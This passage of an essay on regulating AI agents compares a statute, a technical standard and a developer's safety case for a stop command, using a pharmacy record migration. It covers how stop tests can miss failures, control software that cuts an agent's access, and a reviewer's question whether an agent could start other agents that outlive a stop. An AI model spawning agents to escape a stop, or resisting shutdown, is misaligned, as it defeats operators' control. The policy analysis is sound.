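That income pays for drafting, so the case creates a conflict between free access to the law and the supply of good standards. *IBR and Fair Use* (Gesmer and Updegrove, 2026) argues that Congress should act because the courts have underestimated the threat to standards bodies. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, the judges accepted that using private standards saves public money and brings in expertise, but they pointed out that a company can face penalties for breaching a text that isn't in the public code.

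### A stop command, drafted three ways

Suppose a legislature wants every AI agent to stop when an authorised person tells it to. One agent is moving a pharmacy chain's prescription records to a new database in batches of 500. For a few seconds during each batch, its records are in neither database. If the agent stops then, 500 patients may be unable to collect their medicine until someone repairs the records.

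The statute might contain one sentence.

> A company that operates an AI agent shall ensure that it stops when an authorised person tells it to.

A technical standard would add times and a test.

> After a valid stop command, the agent shall begin no new step. It shall complete or reverse the current step and halt within 60 seconds. It shall do so in each of 300 tests, with commands given at random moments.

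The developer's safety case would make a claim about this particular system.

> Claim: A stop command halts the agent within 60 seconds in at least 999 of every 1,000 cases, and no stop leaves a prescription unreadable.

| Question | Statute | Technical standard | Safety-case claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider check it? | Largely, from a reliable activity log | Yes, with the log and a clock | Only with the developer's evidence |
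| Will its meaning last? | "Stops" probably will; "AI agent" may not | Sixty seconds may soon seem slow | The developer can revise it with each version |
| Does it come up often? | Yes, so unclear wording would cause repeated disputes | Often enough to test | Often enough to count, but less so in mid-batch |
| Is it a value choice? | Yes: a person can overrule the machine | Partly: the time limit also affects how much harm a stop does | Partly: the developer chooses the failure rate |
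| Who has to judge it? | Investigators and courts | A test technician | A reviewer who can find flaws in the argument |

The statute gives the worst result when the agent is in the middle of a batch. Read literally, it requires the agent to stop at once and leave 500 prescriptions unfinished. A court could instead read "stops" as allowing an orderly finish, but that reading might also allow an agent with six hours of work left to complete it.

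The standard deals with this by letting the agent finish or reverse its current step. That approach fails if a step takes three minutes and can't be reversed, because the agent must then either exceed the time limit or damage the database.

Its test is also weaker than it looks. If the dangerous moments make up 2% of the running time, only about six of the 300 commands will fall within them. Six clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% at those moments. The committee could lower that limit to about 1% by requiring another 300 tests in mid-batch.

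The safety case can take account of how the system is built. The developer might show that a stop command goes to separate control software, which can cut off the agent's access to both databases, so the stop doesn't depend on the model obeying. The developer might also show that the software copies each batch before moving it. A good reviewer would ask whether the agent could have started other agents that keep running, or whether someone with a stolen password could stop the agent. A regulator without such a reviewer would do better to rely on the standard's test.

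Evidence from real use would help. The claim of 999 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 stops without a failure. If customers stop such agents 1,000 times a day, the developer can collect that many in three days. But only 20 of those daily stops would come at a dangerous moment, so proving the claim for those moments would take about five months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

None of the drafts settles whether an agent should obey a stop command from an authorised person who knows that stopping will cause harm. The best reason for obeying is that the person may have noticed something the agent has missed, such as that the agent is corrupting every record it moves. An exception for harm would let a faulty agent continue because it had misjudged the danger. But a manager who presses the stop button may not know that 500 prescriptions are in transit.

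Two kinds of stop would deal with most of this. An orderly stop would let the agent reach a safe state, and an immediate stop would override everything else. The screen could show what an immediate stop would interrupt, without delaying it. The legislature would still have to decide who may use each one, including whether a public official may. A revised statute could read:

> The operator shall give authorised persons an immediate stop that works whatever the agent is doing and an orderly stop that brings it to a safe state, as defined by regulations that the Secretary shall issue.

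The last clause is the kind of specific delegation that US courts still respect. The Secretary could define a safe state differently for a database and a factory robot, and adopt the 60-second limit from the technical standard. The Secretary would also have to decide how often an orderly stop may fail, because the revised statute doesn't set a figure either.
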